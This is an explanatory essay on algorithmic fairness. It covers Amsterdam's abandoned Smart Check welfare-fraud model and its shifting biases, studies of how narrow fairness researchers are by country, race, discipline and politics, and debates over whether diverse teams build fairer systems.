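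Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every benefit application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first check, flag fewer people and find more real errors. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would review each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

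The city had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of those flagged who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
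| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three of the measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on one. The city chose the third measure, the "false positive share", to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the second because it thought that measure was too focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

The false positive share differs from the false positive rate in an important way:

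false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The figures in the table imply that about 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones really needed investigation. Given these base rates, suppose the city had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share. The model would still have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants, so ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS would still apply.

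### What welfare recipients advised

The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city first presented the plan to the council in late 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

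In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Goelzer's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's reasons. The council considered it discriminatory to treat facts such as year of birth as signs of risk. It objected to using so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms.

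The developers removed age and some other variables, and continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The elected city council also had little say. Its members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it.

### The test, the correction and the pilot

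The city first tested the model in May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's advice. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organizations do before they introduce an algorithm. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

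To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse for the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and risk in the data, and the gap in the false positive share almost disappeared.

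The correction improved the chosen measure but worsened disparities that the measure did not capture. The gap in the share of wrong flags grew. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, became even more disadvantaged. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

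The city's account is more favorable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is easier to check because it published the underlying counts, but those counts came from the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The deciding point, which appears in both accounts, was that the city could not show that the model did not discriminate.

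The model probably flagged too many people because problem cases were overrepresented in its training data. More than half of those cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. The developers could have reduced the number of flags by raising the cutoff, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. He had warned that correcting for nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, with a bias that would be hard to detect. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot later that month, though the project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimates it spent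 about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What wider participation could have prevented

If the Participation Council had been able to veto the project, no applicant would have faced a needless investigation because of Smart Check, and the city would have saved whatever it spent after March 2022. A vote like the one in WeBuildAI would not have had this effect. The council could have voted on how much assets or earlier benefits should count, but it said the city should not score applicants at all, and in a ranking of scoring rules it could not have chosen that option unless someone had added it to the ballot.

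Participation could also have changed what the city tested. Welfare recipients might well have asked about parents, since Amsterdam had used an older Dutch scoring system that counted parenthood as a risk factor. They could have suggested a different project too. Van der Vliet and other advocates were more worried about the cost of living, constant paperwork and the city's distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

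Amsterdam has since tried involving residents for longer. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel* describes a group formed in 2024 that works alongside experts and officials throughout a project on image recognition in public spaces. Members have time to understand the technology, but the panel requires a lot of their time and includes few people. The Participation Council no longer exists.

Panels could not have prevented some other failures. Discussion would not have predicted that the bias would reverse, which the city discovered only when it tried the model on new applications. Participants also could not have removed the conflict between definitions that arises when base rates differ.

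A veto in March 2022 would also have had a drawback, because the city discovered its caseworkers' bias by testing Smart Check and might never have looked for it otherwise. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the finding, and said recipients had always called the existing system discriminatory. Caseworkers now do the first check again, and the city has several times postponed a promised report on their biases.

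## Since 2019: who does fairness research and what it studies

Even when a city consults its residents, as Amsterdam did, it still chooses mostly among definitions and correction methods that researchers have already developed. Critics argue that these researchers are too similar to one another to choose well for everyone else, so this section first examines how similar they are.

A research community can be narrow in at least four ways. Its members may be mostly of one sex or race (demographic narrowness), work in a few countries and use data from them (geographic), have similar training (disciplinary), or share similar politics (political). Researchers have measured geographic narrowness many times. They have measured demographic and disciplinary narrowness less often and less reliably, and political narrowness hardly at all.

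### Where the authors and the data come from

In *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024) examined papers published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT and a similar conference, AIES. They kept the 139 that used a formal fairness definition and a model for making decisions. American institutions accounted for 78.0% of the authors' affiliations, followed by German institutions with 3.5%, while Indian institutions accounted for 1.9%. Of the datasets, 72.6% came from the United States and 8.5% from Germany.

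*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined where the people studied in FAccT papers come from. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, psychologists' term for the unusual populations behind most of their experiments. Of 416 FAccT papers from the same five years, 128 used data about people whose country the researchers could identify. In 84% of these, all the people came from Western countries, which hold less than 12% of the world's population, and in 63% they all came from the United States. Only 7% of the papers drew entirely on non-Western countries. Septiandri and colleagues also calculated from an earlier study's data that 76% of papers at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, drew only on Western participants.

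Much of this comes from reusing the same records. About 70% of the 128 papers relied entirely on existing datasets. American census records on income appeared in 18% of the papers, the COMPAS records in 16% and the German credit data in 10%. Shared datasets let researchers compare methods, and their reuse has continued. Narla tested ideas on the COMPAS records in 2026, as did Elzayn and Goldin. Septiandri and colleagues also report that 93.6% of all participants were American, but they counted a dataset again for every paper that used it, so the 1,000 Germans in the credit data became 13,000. The figure therefore measures how heavily the field relies on American records rather than how many different people it has studied.

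Septiandri and colleagues ranked countries by how often FAccT and CHI papers studied them, relative to population. Richer, more educated and more democratic countries tended to rank higher at both conferences, but this tendency was weaker at FAccT (correlations of 0.31 to 0.36) than at CHI (0.46 to 0.50). The method uses only the order of countries, so it ignores the size of the American lead.

### How researchers divide people into groups

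The studies in Chien and colleagues' sample mostly sorted people into two groups. Studies of gender usually compared women with men, and when a dataset had a third category, researchers generally left it out. For race, the most common pairs were Black and white, and African American and everyone else. Studies often divided age groups at 25 or 65, which Chien and colleagues link to American rules about adulthood, dependence and retirement.

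Merging groups has a practical advantage, because rates for small groups are noisy. But it can also hide the unfairness that a test is meant to find. Suppose a lender approves 50% of Black applicants, 60% of white applicants and 20% of Hispanic applicants. If three-quarters of the non-Black applicants are white and the rest are Hispanic, the approval rate for non-Black applicants is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

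Comparing Black applicants with everyone else would show perfect demographic parity, even though Hispanic applicants are far less likely than anyone else to get a loan.

In 89.7% of the papers, the authors did not define their labels. Most also did not say whether people had classified themselves or been classified by someone else. Cleary, by contrast, reported in 1966 that judges had sorted students by race from photographs. When a paper omits these details, another team cannot tell whether its "Black" or "young" group resembles the one in that paper. The authors acknowledged limitations of their data in only 15.9% of the papers.

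### What an American frame misses in India

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, give the most detailed account of what fairness research leaves out. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts who work with marginalized Indian communities, and studied how Indian institutions use AI. They also checked the 138 FAccT papers from 2019 and 2020 and found only one that dealt substantially with a non-Western setting, a study of predictive policing in New Delhi.

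American debate about fairness focuses mostly on race and gender, but an auditor in India would also have to examine caste and religion. Caste is a ranked social identity that people inherit at birth. Dalits, who are at the bottom of the hierarchy, make up about 17% of the population, and Muslims about 14%. A system with no record of caste can still infer it from a surname or a traditional occupation. A postal code can reveal a person's race in American cities because of their history of segregation, but many Indian postal codes contain slums next to expensive houses. The meaning of such data also varies within India, since a motorbike is a sign of wealth in a village but is seen as a nuisance in Mumbai.

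The records leave people out. At the time of the study, half of Indians had no internet access, and most of them were women, rural residents and members of indigenous communities. Several of the experts worried about apps that map areas unsafe for women. The apps' users are mostly middle class and tend to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum neighborhoods as unsafe, which could bring more police there.

Fairness definitions also assume that each record describes one person. In India, family members often share a phone, and male heads of household answer surveys on behalf of women. One of the experts had found that many women borrowed in male relatives' names because they expected credit scores to favor men. Suppose a lender's records show 100 loans to men, 80 of them repaid, but women took out 20 of those loans and repaid them all. The men's real repayment rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and the women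 have no credit history. The lender could satisfy equal opportunity on these records and still misjudge both groups.

Remedies depend on institutions too. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute American bans on facial recognition to public data, active journalists, informed legislators and companies that respond to complaints. The Indian experts said people had very few ways to complain, and feared that automation would remove the local officials who help when a payment stops. One of them explained that when a central server makes the decision, "communities don't even know what has gone wrong". In Amsterdam, by contrast, an official had the power to stop the Smart Check pilot.

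Indian law also makes different definitions of fairness practical. The constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for Dalits, indigenous communities and other disadvantaged groups. Nearly all the experts discussed them as a way to make algorithms fair. A reservation sets the share of places a group must receive, so it is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity. American courts have struck down various quotas, so researchers working under American law have less reason to develop such methods.

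The interviews cannot show how often these problems occur. The experts spoke on behalf of marginalized communities, 12 of them lived outside India, and the authors worked for Google. But several of the problems, such as shared phones and mixed postal codes, make a standard American audit unreliable wherever they occur.

### Beyond two conferences

Sambasivan and colleagues presented their work at FAccT, but it would probably not have met the conditions for Chien and colleagues' count, because it proposes no formal definition and tests no model. That count therefore describes one kind of paper at two conferences. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that those conferences had published 1,775 papers by July 2025, compared with the 681 from which Chien and colleagues started.

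In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) classified a broader set of papers, 1,570 in computer science and law, by title and abstract. Among papers whose title or abstract named a place, 82 concerned the United States, 60 Europe, 9 China and 7 India. In earlier years, only about 5% of papers had first authors in the Global South, which they define as Africa, most of Asia, South America and the Caribbean. They report an "almost 20% uptick" in 2023. Because their definition includes China, the increase may not mean much more work from poor countries.

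They also describe a system that worked badly in another country. When the pandemic prevented British A-level exams, an algorithm predicted students' grades, including those of students in Bangladesh who take the same exams. It relied partly on mock exams, which schools there do not usually hold, so they hurriedly arranged tests that students had little time to prepare for. Where a school had no digital records of past results, the algorithm used international averages, which were often lower than the school's real results.

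The range of topics has widened, with the share of papers on a specific field, such as health or employment, rising from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. But Lenders and Oloo found only eight papers from a 15-year period that focused on people with disabilities. A single label for disability would serve these people poorly, since a blind applicant may need more time for an online test, while someone who has been ill may have a gap in their work history.

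The most recent count, *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), covers 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all published since 2015. At least one author worked in the United States in 56% of them, compared with 81% in Chien and colleagues' sample. The lower figure may not mean a decline, because the newer sample covers more years and sources and includes subjects such as health care and language models. First authors at American institutions wrote 48.7% of all the papers and 58.3% of those on general fairness, whose definitions and methods other areas tend to borrow. First authors at Chinese institutions wrote 17.2% of the papers on language models and 1.3% of those on general fairness. The search covered mainly English-language databases, which probably exaggerates the American share, but Shrestha and colleagues doubt that better coverage would reverse the pattern.

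Some of this imbalance is common to AI research as a whole. Figures in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) imply that authors in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, contributed about 1% of the papers at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2025. In Shrestha and colleagues' sample, first authors in India alone wrote 2.9% of the papers. The measures differ, but there is no sign here that fairness research includes poorer countries less than AI research as a whole does. China, however, is a major force in machine learning but nearly absent from work on general fairness.

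Research topics have changed less than one might expect. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems published since 2014 at FAccT, at two general AI conferences and in the main publications on language processing. Gender featured in 79.9% of the papers, race or ethnicity in 30.2% and religion in 19.1%, while very few dealt with caste. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only women and men. Researchers often explained that labeled data on gender were easy to find. Most of the papers (82%) never defined bias in words and gave only examples or a formula.

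Much of the work on poorer countries concerns India and its neighbors, according to *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025). The paper recommends that FAccT and AIES stop requiring authors to attend in person, because visas and travel to rich countries are expensive and difficult to arrange.

### Origin, sex and race

*A scientometric analysis of fairness in health AI literature* (Alberto, Alberto and colleagues, 2024) covers 375 papers on fairness in medical AI. It records where their authors come from as well as their affiliations, which show only where they work. The table gives the results for first authors.

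| | Come from | Work in |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.7% | 58.7% |
| All high-income countries | 84.8% | 92.5% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| Low-income countries | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Counts of affiliations therefore miss some researchers who grew up in poorer countries. Country of origin is also an imperfect measure of diversity. Many of the experts in India described the country's AI engineers as mostly men from privileged classes and castes, so a larger group of Indian authors might still include no Dalits.

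The medical papers had 1,984 authors, of whom 60% were men, 64% were white and 4.5% were Black. The researchers looked for authors' self-descriptions but sometimes judged sex and race from photographs, and they left out people who identified as multiracial or nonbinary. Fairness research has the same problem with labels. Acuna and Liang's *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (2021) compared conferences such as FAccT and AIES with traditional computer science conferences. White authors were more common at the ethics conferences, and the share of Black authors was similar. Tafesse adds in *Blooming in Muddy Waters* that people of color have done much to set the field's agenda but remain underrepresented among conference participants. These counts do not include whether authors have ever been refused a loan or held in jail before trial.

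### Disciplines and politics

The best evidence on researchers' training and opinions is *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which classified the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and surveyed its authors, reviewers and organizers. It labeled 61% of the papers as science or engineering and 30% as humanities, social science or arts. About 11% involved philosophy and 10% law. Most work on fairness concerned unequal outcomes between groups, and few papers examined whether the procedure behind a decision was fair.

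The field includes several disciplines, but each overlooks some topics. Lenders and Oloo found that about 21% of papers by legal scholars focused on a particular group of people, compared with 7% by computer scientists. But legal scholars wrote almost entirely about classification or AI in general, and rarely about specific technologies.

Some of Laufer and colleagues' respondents complained of insularity. They thought researchers at the conference neglected the real problems of affected communities and tended to improve technologies without asking whether anyone should use them. Others thought the inquiry was too narrow, with too much machine learning and debates that assumed familiarity with American values. The respondents also disagreed among themselves. One reported "true disdain towards engineers", and another saw a split between people who value gradual progress and those who want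 a revolution.

Politically, the respondents were much more alike. Of the 54 who described their views, 67% chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The rest used their own words, most often "socialist". The respondents were not a random sample. Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 people and received 60 replies, a response rate of 6.5%, and people who felt out of place may have been less likely to answer. If the 54 had been randomly sampled from a community that was 10% conservative or libertarian, the chance of finding none would have been about 0.3%. Laufer and colleagues, who all describe themselves as liberal or left-wing, began the study partly because they were concerned about a lack of political diversity.

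They also counted words that psychologists associate with different moral values. More than half of the matches were words such as "fair" and "bias", but fairness is the conference's subject, so this is weak evidence about anyone's politics. Political views were the strongest predictor of people's judgments in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' survey on bail, so a larger and more representative survey of researchers' politics would be useful.

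## Since 2020: the argument that a narrow research community defeats its own aim

A field whose members resemble one another can still do good work, and nobody expects bridge engineers to represent everyone who crosses a bridge. Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), in *No computation without representation*, argue that fairness research is different, because the groups it most often studies are scarce in the computing departments that produce it. With its unstated steps filled in, their argument runs as follows:

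1. Choosing a fairness definition, and the outcome it applies to, is a value judgment.
2. People make such judgments from what they know, which depends partly on how they have lived.
3. A field that lacks the people affected will therefore miss things that matter to them.
4. Its methods will then fail those people.
5. A field that lacks the people it wants to protect also contradicts its own aim, however good its methods are.

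The claim about value judgments is the strongest step in the argument. The proofs of 2016 and 2017 show which definitions conflict but not which one to give up, and test researchers in the 1970s could not settle that choice either. The other steps in the argument need evidence.

Kuhlman and colleagues reviewed papers from the 2019 meetings of FAccT and AIES that tested fairness measures or corrections on data. The protected trait was race in 26 of the 57 experiments, gender in 18, age in 10 and another trait in 3. The researchers compared this with a 2018 survey of 169 PhD-granting computing programs in the United States and Canada. Men made up 77.7% of computer science students, Black students 2.0% and Latino students 1.7%. The last two figures look especially low because 62.6% of the students came from abroad. If the survey counted foreign students separately, Black and Latino students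 each made up about 5% of the rest, still well below their shares of the US population.

The two sets of numbers partly undercut the argument. Women and Black Americans were scarce in computing, yet researchers studied gender and race far more than any other characteristics. So researchers do study groups that are scarce in their field, at least when American law protects those groups and a popular dataset records them. Neglect is easier to show for disability and caste.

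Researchers can also misread the situation of a group they study often. Kuhlman and colleagues give the example of medical treatment. Suppose a hospital treats 40 of every 100 patients in each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity. In the first group, 50 patients need treatment. In the second, 80 do, because its members have trouble getting appointments and arrive sicker. The hospital meets at most 80% of the need in the first group and 50% in the second. Equal opportunity would expose the gap if the records showed who needed treatment. But doctors who distrust the second group's reports of pain will understate its need in the records, so an auditor has to learn about that distrust from another source.

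### Missed errors and missing authority

The argument makes two complaints, one about knowledge and one about legitimacy. The first is that a narrow field makes mistakes that a broader one would catch. The second is that the wrong people are deciding, even if they decide well. Evidence of errors can support the first complaint, but the second needs a moral argument about who is entitled to a say.

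*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a Computing Community Consortium (CCC) workshop, lists the question of who gets to decide how algorithms are designed and used as a fairness concern in its own right, alongside discrimination and the failure to treat people as individuals. It separately notes that people often blame unfair algorithms on an "insufficiently diverse research team", but that nobody had systematically documented how biased programmers or diverse teams affect the systems they build.

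### Three cases

The best-known case is Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial face analysis systems by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini, who is Black, had earlier found that face detection software failed to detect her face. The study showed that the systems performed much worse on women and on people with darker skin. Kuhlman and colleagues attribute this to training data with too few such faces, and suggest that designers may not think about skin colors other than their own. CCC takes the study to imply that having more programmers with dark skin would have prevented the failure.

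That implication goes further than the evidence. Buolamwini's experience gave her a reason to look for a problem others had overlooked, which supports the claim that people judge from what they know. But a company could have found the same problem by calculating error rates separately for each skin type, regardless of who worked there. Once Buolamwini and Gebru published their test photographs, other researchers could use them without sharing Buolamwini's experience, and three of the 2019 papers in Kuhlman and colleagues' review did so.

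Software developers report similar discoveries in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026), which collected accounts from 25 people on four AI projects at a company operating in Brazil and Portugal. One participant said that having a deaf colleague had led the team to reconsider how people would interact with its product. Before that, accessibility had been a side issue. Two others said that teams including both men and women had noticed features designed around men's experience.

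These accounts are plausible, but participants gave them when asked about the benefits of diversity. The researchers did not measure bias in the finished systems or compare them with the work of more uniform teams. Of the 25 participants, 20 were white and one was Black, so the study also provides little evidence about racial diversity.

The third case is harder to interpret. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated that as a measure of medical need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at any given score the Black patients were considerably sicker. Ragnedda and Ruiu report in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026) that a closer measure of need would have raised the share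 of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm was, as they put it, "competently predicting the wrong thing". Suppose hospitals spend $1,000 a year on each chronic illness for a white patient and $750 for a Black patient, and the program admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $6,000. A white patient then needs six illnesses to qualify and a Black patient needs eight, even if every prediction is correct. An auditor who checked the score against costs would find it perfectly calibrated in both groups.

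Kuhlman and colleagues think a diverse team might have noticed the error, but they acknowledge that Obermeyer and colleagues did not discuss this, and nobody has tested it. To catch the error, someone had to know that the algorithm predicted costs and that hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. A white health economist might have been more likely to know about the spending than a Black programmer with no experience of health care. A Black patient who had struggled to get treatment might have suspected the disparity, but would probably never have learned what the algorithm predicted. The case therefore supports bringing in people who know how hospitals treat Black patients. Hiring more Black engineers would help only to the extent that they had that knowledge and a chance to question the choice to predict costs.

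Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on who is on the team. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why any stand-in, such as cost, represents the real goal. A team that had to write down why cost represents need might have noticed the problem, though people who share a mistaken assumption can also write it down and approve it.

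### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested part of the argument directly. They recruited about 400 engineers, most from a university machine-learning course and the rest from a freelance website. Each engineer had to build a program that predicted people's mathematics scores from the kind of information found on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people. The true scores came from an international test of adult skills, so the researchers could measure every error. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

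The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received training data in which some kinds of people were missing or scarce, as often happens in practice. Another received data without this problem. The other two received the flawed data with a short reminder about bias, and one of them also received a plain-language guide to correcting such data.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. Reminders made predictions more accurate by making them less erratic, but not by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only a reminder.

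Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased programs if they were women, belonged to a minority, or showed less implicit bias about gender and careers on a psychological test. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a more diverse workforce automatically produces fairer systems.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about some groups than about others. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or roughly 115 people, but only about 5% were Black or Latino, or around 20 people across four conditions. A benefit from hiring more Black engineers would have had to be very large to show up.

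The experiment also left out the decisions where a different background might matter most. Cowgill and colleagues had already chosen what to predict and how to measure success, so an engineer who thought a mathematics test was a poor way to judge job applicants could not have acted on that opinion. Because the mistake in the health-care algorithm was a choice of this kind, the experiment cannot show whether a different team would have avoided it.

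A second finding supports mixed teams for another reason. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, and the pattern was clearest for gender. Averaging the predictions of two men therefore improved accuracy less than averaging those of a man and a woman. If two programs have equally large errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

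σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Suppose two programs each have an error variance of 100. Averaging their outputs reduces the variance to 80 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and to 60 if the correlation is 0.2. The less similar pair has a lower combined error variance even though its individual programs are no better.

Averaging predictions removes only the errors that people do not share. If flawed data lead every engineer to underestimate women's scores by five points, the average will also be five points too low. Since most of the bias came from the data, a mixed team can produce more accurate predictions without producing fairer ones. Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to their setting.

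### Standpoint theory

If experience matters, why did the women and minority engineers do no better? Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy, offers one answer. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025), Fazelpour and Fleisher divide it into three claims:

- What people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation (the situated knowledge thesis).
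- A standpoint is a set of concepts, skills and habits of attention that people develop by reflecting together on a form of oppression and resisting it. Nobody has one simply by belonging to a group (the achievement thesis).
- On some subjects, people who have developed such a standpoint know more than those who have not (the epistemic advantage thesis).

Someone held in jail before trial learns, for example, that people can lose their jobs after a few days' detention. She may think she was just unlucky. If she compares experiences with other former detainees and campaigns with them to change the bail system, she may come to see which harms are common and which facts in a court record mislead judges. A lawyer who works closely with them can learn much of this too, while a former detainee who never discusses her detention may not.

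On this view, a woman who writes a program to predict mathematics scores has no special insight into gaps in the training data unless she has worked on that problem. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore warn against assuming that filling a quota provides the relevant knowledge. They recommend working with community leaders, advocacy groups and other organizations whose members are more likely to have it.

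The achievement thesis makes the theory more believable but harder to test. If a member of a group overlooks a problem, a defender of the theory can always reply that the member had not yet achieved the standpoint. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide in advance who counts as having achieved it, for instance by years of work in a tenants' or prisoners' organization, and then check whether those people find more errors. None of the studies described here did that.

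The argument about fairness research doesn't depend on the full theory. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that a weaker view, feminist empiricism, explains much of the same pattern by differences in the evidence people have. A person who has been through a bail hearing has seen things that most programmers have not. The argument requires only that some of those things are relevant and hard to find in a dataset.

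### The theorem about diverse problem solvers

Supporters of diversity also often cite a mathematical result from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Hong and Page modeled people as procedures that search for the best solution to a problem, and found that a team chosen at random from a diverse population of capable solvers could beat a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tended to be alike.

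*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example of how this can happen. A problem has four possible solutions, a to d, and d is the best. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Starting point | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
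| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Of the solvers working alone, Solver 1 does best. But from a, it gets only as far as b, and more copies of Solver 1 would get stuck there too. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and Solver 1 can then move from c to d, so together they always find the best solution.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem contains little more than this. She showed that it is false as stated because it needs a further assumption that no two solutions have the same value, and she argued that the corrected version is trivial. Suppose there are six different solvers and an unlimited supply of copies of each. If we pick 50 at random, we will almost certainly get at least one of each kind, and the theorem assumes that all six kinds together always succeed. If we instead pick 10,000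 at random and keep the best 50, we will almost certainly get 50 copies of the same solver, a group that an employer could not hire from real applicants and that the theorem assumes will sometimes fail.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which does not need such large groups. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated it. The simulation arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 4, 5 and 12, and moved forward whenever one of its steps led to a better solution. When it got stuck, the next solver took over. Groups of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for groups of the nine best solvers, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. On one circle, all nine of the best solvers used steps of 4 and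 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Thompson attributed the result to randomness. When she chose groups to be as different as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random group. However, that measure treats a solver who tries steps of 1, 2, 3 as completely different from one who tries 3, 1, 2, although both use the same three lengths. Grim and colleagues chose groups that covered as many step lengths as possible, and these beat the random groups. This part of the reply to Thompson seems right, because variety did help in the simulation as long as it gave a group more step lengths to try.

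The result does not hold for every kind of problem. When values are completely random, the best solvers on one circle are just lucky and do no better than others on the next. Grim and colleagues gave nearby solutions similar values, so that skill carried over from one problem to another. Groups of the best solvers then beat random groups by a small margin, for example 0.760 to 0.756 out of a maximum of 1. When solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths, random groups won again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

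A more basic problem with applying the theorem to disputes about fairness is that it assumes all the solvers value the solutions in the same way, as Romaniega points out. In the loan example, a lender may prefer Rule 2 because it leads to fewer defaults, while someone who cares most about equal error rates prefers Rule 1. They disagree about what the rule should achieve. Once people have agreed on a goal, such as finding more cancers in every group, a team with varied methods may reach it sooner, but the theorem gives no reason to let a diverse group choose the goal.

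It also concerns different ways of solving problems, which may not correspond to differences in sex or race. The experiment with engineers is more useful because it found a measurable link between gender and errors. The experiment also involved estimating numbers. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research had found diversity to matter more than individual ability in that kind of task, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical problems.

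### Identity, opinion and expertise

Critics of the argument say that identity does not determine what anyone thinks. Two Black researchers may disagree about demographic parity as sharply as two white ones. The evidence on public opinion supports the critics, since race, sex and education hardly predicted people's views about bail algorithms, while politics did.

But the argument depends only on a difference in what people tend to know or notice, and the correlated errors in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment are a small example of such a difference. In the bail survey, having attended a hearing was also linked to some opinions. The objection does show that a field can't learn what Black defendants think by asking its Black members, most of whom have probably never been defendants.

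Others hold that political or disciplinary variety matters more than demographic variety. Fairness research seems to include very few conservatives, and disputes about the definitions, such as whether to give each group a proportional share or apply the same cutoff to everyone, partly follow political lines. *Great minds think different*, an article on gene editing, cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people with different political temperaments may solve political problems better together. Extending that view to fairness research is an argument by analogy, and nobody appears to have tested whether politically mixed teams do such research better. But the argument for demographic variety applies here too. If people notice what their own lives and beliefs prepare them to notice, a field of liberals will tend to leave liberal assumptions unexamined.

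Disciplinary variety has better support, because knowledge of health care could have exposed the error in the health-care algorithm. Fazelpour and Fleisher count training in different disciplines, along with differences in sex or race, among the kinds of diversity that can improve a group's work. They write that people who differ in these ways may bring different knowledge and methods, and may share information more carefully because they don't assume everyone else already knows it. The benefits are greatest for complex and uncertain tasks and may be slight for routine ones.

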